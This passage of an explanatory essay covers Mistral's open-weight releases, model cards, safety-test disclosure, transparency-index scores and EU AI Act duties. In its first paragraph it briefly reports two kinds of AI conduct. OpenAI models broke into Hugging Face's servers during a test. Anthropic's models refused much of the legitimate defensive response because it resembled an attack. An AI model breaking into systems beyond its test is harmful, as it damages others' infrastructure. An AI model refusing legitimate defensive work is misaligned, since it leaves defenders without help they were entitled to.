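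Two events that summer, both described in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), gave the defenders better evidence than they had in 2023. In June, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks, and customers who relied on them had no say. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nobody could have suspended that model remotely. The same permanence alarmed people about Mistral's torrent, but it is an advantage in an emergency.

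In a post of 27 July, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company refused to sign the letter. He wrote that Anthropic does not want a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and speaks well of proposals that would exempt weaker ones. He mainly disagrees with the letter about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas vaccinating a population takes years. Software is easier to defend, because a defender can use the same model to find and patch the flaw.

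Some defenders regard mandatory testing as a ban under another name, an accusation Iaso (2026) makes directly in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*. It has some force, because users can retrain an open model to undo its refusals, so one with dangerous abilities might have no way to pass. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, wrote in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander (2026) nevertheless favors waiting. He expects smaller attacks to come first and push governments into acting before a catastrophe, and he notes that the median bioterrorism incident on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He also gives the best objection to his own view, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

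Mistral 7B would almost certainly fall below any threshold in this debate. Large 4 has about 140 times as many parameters, and Mistral reports that the preview version solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Mensch's analogy doesn't cover attackers who run the model themselves, because making application makers responsible does nothing about them. That probably mattered little with a small model that gave crude answers, but it matters much more with one that can find and exploit real flaws in software. The marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor judged low in 2024 therefore needs to be measured again for each new generation.

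Those measurements help the public only if someone publishes them. The open letter praises benchmarking and red teaming and asks the government to fund shared evaluation tools, but it doesn't commit its signatories to test their own models before release or to disclose what they find.

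## What minimum documentation should contain, and what Mistral has published since

When Mistral posted its first link, a template for documenting models had existed for about five years. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every model they release. They suggested nine sections:

- **Model details:** who made the model and when, its version and type, how they trained it, its licence, and where to send questions
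- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope
- **Factors:** groups of people, equipment or conditions that may change how well the model works
- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why it chose those measures
- **Evaluation data:** what the developer tested the model on
- **Training data:** the same detail where possible, and otherwise a minimum, such as how the data divides among the relevant factors
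- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- **Ethical considerations**
- **Caveats and recommendations**

Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope entry. Mitchell and colleagues also said that developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques in the section on model details.

The proposal predates general-purpose chatbots. Its two worked examples are a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments, and it focuses mainly on the risk that a model may work worse for some people than for others. None of the nine sections is about misuse. But the advice to break results down also suits chatbots, because their performance can vary with the subject of a request much as face recognition varies with skin tone. On SimpleSafetyTests, for instance, Mistral's chat model did much worse on fraud than on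 child abuse, a difference that an average would hide.

### How much should a developer have to publish?

The minimum could be just the weights and a licence. Mistral's torrents came close to this, though the company never defended it as a standard. This minimum is appealing because anyone who has a model can test it. But the files leave out a lot. Users had to guess how to run Mistral 7B and Mixtral, and nobody can work out from the weights what the developer tested.

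Röttger wanted the developer to disclose what safety tests it had run, even if it had run none. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and elsewhere, partly follows the same rule. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The scoring notes in CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* list nine indicators on risks and the steps taken to reduce them. A company can earn six of those nine points by stating that it did nothing, for example that it had no outside evaluators or used no mitigations.

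The weakness of this approach is that a developer can comply by admitting that it did no testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about companies that would rather not know what their models can do applies here too. Still, the admission takes one sentence, and application makers who read it will know that they have to do the testing themselves.

Clark's complaint about "zero safety attempts" implies a stricter standard, under which developers test a model and reduce the harm before releasing it. The case for testing first is stronger for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer can't take the weights back. Basic testing also takes little work. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so a student could run it and label the answers by hand. Mitigation is harder to require, since users can undo it and applications differ. A regulator would also have to choose a pass mark. Mistral's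 guardrail prompt cut unsafe answers on SimpleSafetyTests to 10%, and it isn't obvious whether that should pass.

Others, including Dario Amodei, would scale the duties with the model's capability. The European Union's AI Act also does this, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. Scaling makes sense for dangers that grow with ability, such as hacking. It makes less sense for the answers critics collected in 2023, because a weak model can encourage someone to harm themselves about as easily as a strong one. If duties began only at the frontier, Mistral would have had none for Mistral 7B.

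These positions are partly compatible. A government or a hosting site could ask every developer for a very short disclosure and require testing only above some level of capability.

### A one-page record for Mistral 7B Instruct

The record below covers the chat model, because that was the one that gave the harmful answers.

| Entry | What the record could have said | When the information became public |
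|---|---|---|
| File hash | A hash of each Instruct weight file | With the files on Hugging Face; the magnet link apparently identified only the base model |
| Version | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.1 | With Instruct's Hugging Face page |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Blog post of 27 September |
| Intended use | A quick demonstration that developers can fine-tune the base model | After Röttger posted his examples |
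| Training data | Instruct: public instruction datasets on Hugging Face. Base model: undisclosed | Blog post for Instruct; neither the posts nor the paper described the base model's data |
| Safety tests | At release: the results, or "none". Later: declined all 175 unsafe prompts when given the guardrail prompt | Paper of 10 October, with no result for the model without the prompt |
| Known failures | No moderation mechanism; answers many plainly harmful requests | The missing moderation, after Röttger's examples; the failure rates, from outside researchers |
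| Contact | GitHub repository and Discord channel | Blog post of 27 September |

Someone with only the magnet link had none of this for Instruct. Mistral also submitted a transparency report on Mistral 7B for the May 2024 edition of the Index, but the model had been out for about eight months by then.

Mistral could have filled in nearly the whole page on the first day. It knew whether it had trained the model to refuse anything and whether it had run any safety tests, though it did not yet have the guardrail test or the outside researchers' failure rates.

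The hash ties the other entries to one particular file. TheBloke's compressed copy of Instruct has different hashes, so a reader could tell that Mistral's results came from another version. If the developer puts the record inside a torrent, the record can list the hashes of the weight files but not the torrent's own info-hash, which depends on the record's contents. The record should also link to a web page where the developer posts dated corrections.

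### Mistral's own model cards

Mistral AI's documentation site has a page for Mistral 7B under the heading "Model Cards". It gives the release date, version, licence, number of parameters, context length and memory requirements. It has no safety results, moderation notice or information about training data, though it links to the original blog post and the paper. It gives a retirement date of 30 March 2025 and lists Ministral 3 8B as the replacement. The page still links to the weights, and retirement doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded them.

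The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open AI models really are, says the Hugging Face card "just points to a corporate blog post". This is a little harsh, since the card also includes Mistral's line about moderation, but it has little other information.

The card for Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is much longer. Mistral describes the model's architecture, suggests uses and settings, and provides several pages of example code. Under "Known Issues / Limitations", Mistral lists three: specialised reasoning models can outperform Large 3, as can models built mainly for images, and its size makes it hard to run. Mistral compares Large 3 with similar models on capability benchmarks but reports no safety tests. Unlike the corrected 2023 notice, the card doesn't mention whether the model has any moderation.

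Mistral could easily have been candid about safety, since it was candid about software in the same card. The company admitted there that it "sadly didn't have enough time" to make Large 3 work with Transformers, a popular library for running models, and invited the community to help. A similar sentence about safety testing would have met Röttger's standard.

Application makers who look elsewhere find little more information. NVIDIA's card for Large 3 lists the testing data as undisclosed too, and refers readers to Mistral's card for benchmark results.

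Mistral's safety reporting improved with Large 4. When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from about 95% for the preview version. The four competing open models in its comparison refused between 51% and 94%. The prompts came from the cyber-related parts of three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, so outsiders can check these results more easily than those from 2023, which were based on 175 unpublished prompts.

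However, the figure covers only one kind of harm. It does not cover suicide, self-harm, discrimination or illegal drugs, the subjects over which Mistral 7B drew criticism. It is also an average over three tests, and it applies only to the model as Mistral released it.

Mistral has published less about what its outside testers found. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the company described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. The feedback she reports is about control over how long the model reasons. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that a fuller technical report was still to come when Mistral released the weights, so some of the documentation would again follow the release.

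### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Mistral's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 55 out of 100 in May 2024 to 18 in December 2025, while the average for all companies fell from 58 to about 41. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) put Mistral in the bottom group with Midjourney and xAI.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Mistral became two-thirds less transparent. The earlier score was for Mistral 7B, an open-weights model, and the later one was for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model that Mistral offers only as a service. The researchers had also added new indicators and made several of the old ones stricter.

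The index team's source of information about Mistral also changed. For the 2024 edition, companies submitted their own reports and, on average, disclosed enough new information to satisfy 17 more indicators (Stanford CRFM, 2024). Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, so the index team compiled one from public sources with help from an AI agent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

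These changes probably don't explain the whole drop. The team also had to prepare Anthropic's report in 2025, under the same new indicators, and Anthropic lost only five points. Anthropic may have had more public documentation for the team to find, in which case part of Mistral's low score reflects how little it publishes. The switch to a closed model must also have lowered Mistral's score, since Medium 3 scored zero for basic facts such as size and architecture, which Mistral normally publishes for its open models.

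The addition of low-scoring companies contributed to the fall in the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

The individual scores are more useful than the total for judging Mistral's open releases. Medium 3 scored zero on all 20 indicators about training data. An open model would probably have done no better, because Mistral states on its help page, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and applies this to its open models too. Medium 3 earned the point for publishing capability results at release, including 92.1% on the HumanEval coding test, but none for risk results, outside evaluation or mitigations. The Large 3 card, from the same month, has the same imbalance.

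Some other developers of open models disclose far more. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the Index, and IBM and AI21 Labs, both assessed on open models, averaged 81. But releasing weights evidently doesn't make a company open about everything else, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

### What European law requires

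The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes Mistral's large language models, four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
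3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to new models from 2 August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. It gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

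A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. Mistral signed the code.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and usage. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

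If Mistral released Mistral 7B under these rules today, the model wouldn't qualify for the exemption with only a magnet link, because the link comes with no information about usage. It probably would qualify with the blog posts added. Mistral would then have to publish a summary of its training data, which it has consistently declined to discuss. Article 53 wouldn't explicitly require it to tell the public that it had run no safety tests, so the law would have helped researchers who wanted to know about the data more than it would have helped Röttger.

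According to Cornelißen, Large 4's modified MIT licence is free unless the user sells hosting of the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if particular commercial uses need separate permission, so this one probably doesn't qualify. Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) has a similar problem because it excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. Large 3 is under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction on who may use it commercially.

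Large 4 may be too big for the exemption anyway. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a common level of precision. At only a fifth of that speed, the chips would have passed 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, and large training runs usually achieve a higher fraction. If the training did pass 10²⁵ operations, Mistral also has to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act does not require Mistral to put those test results in the model card, where someone deciding whether to download the weights would look for them.
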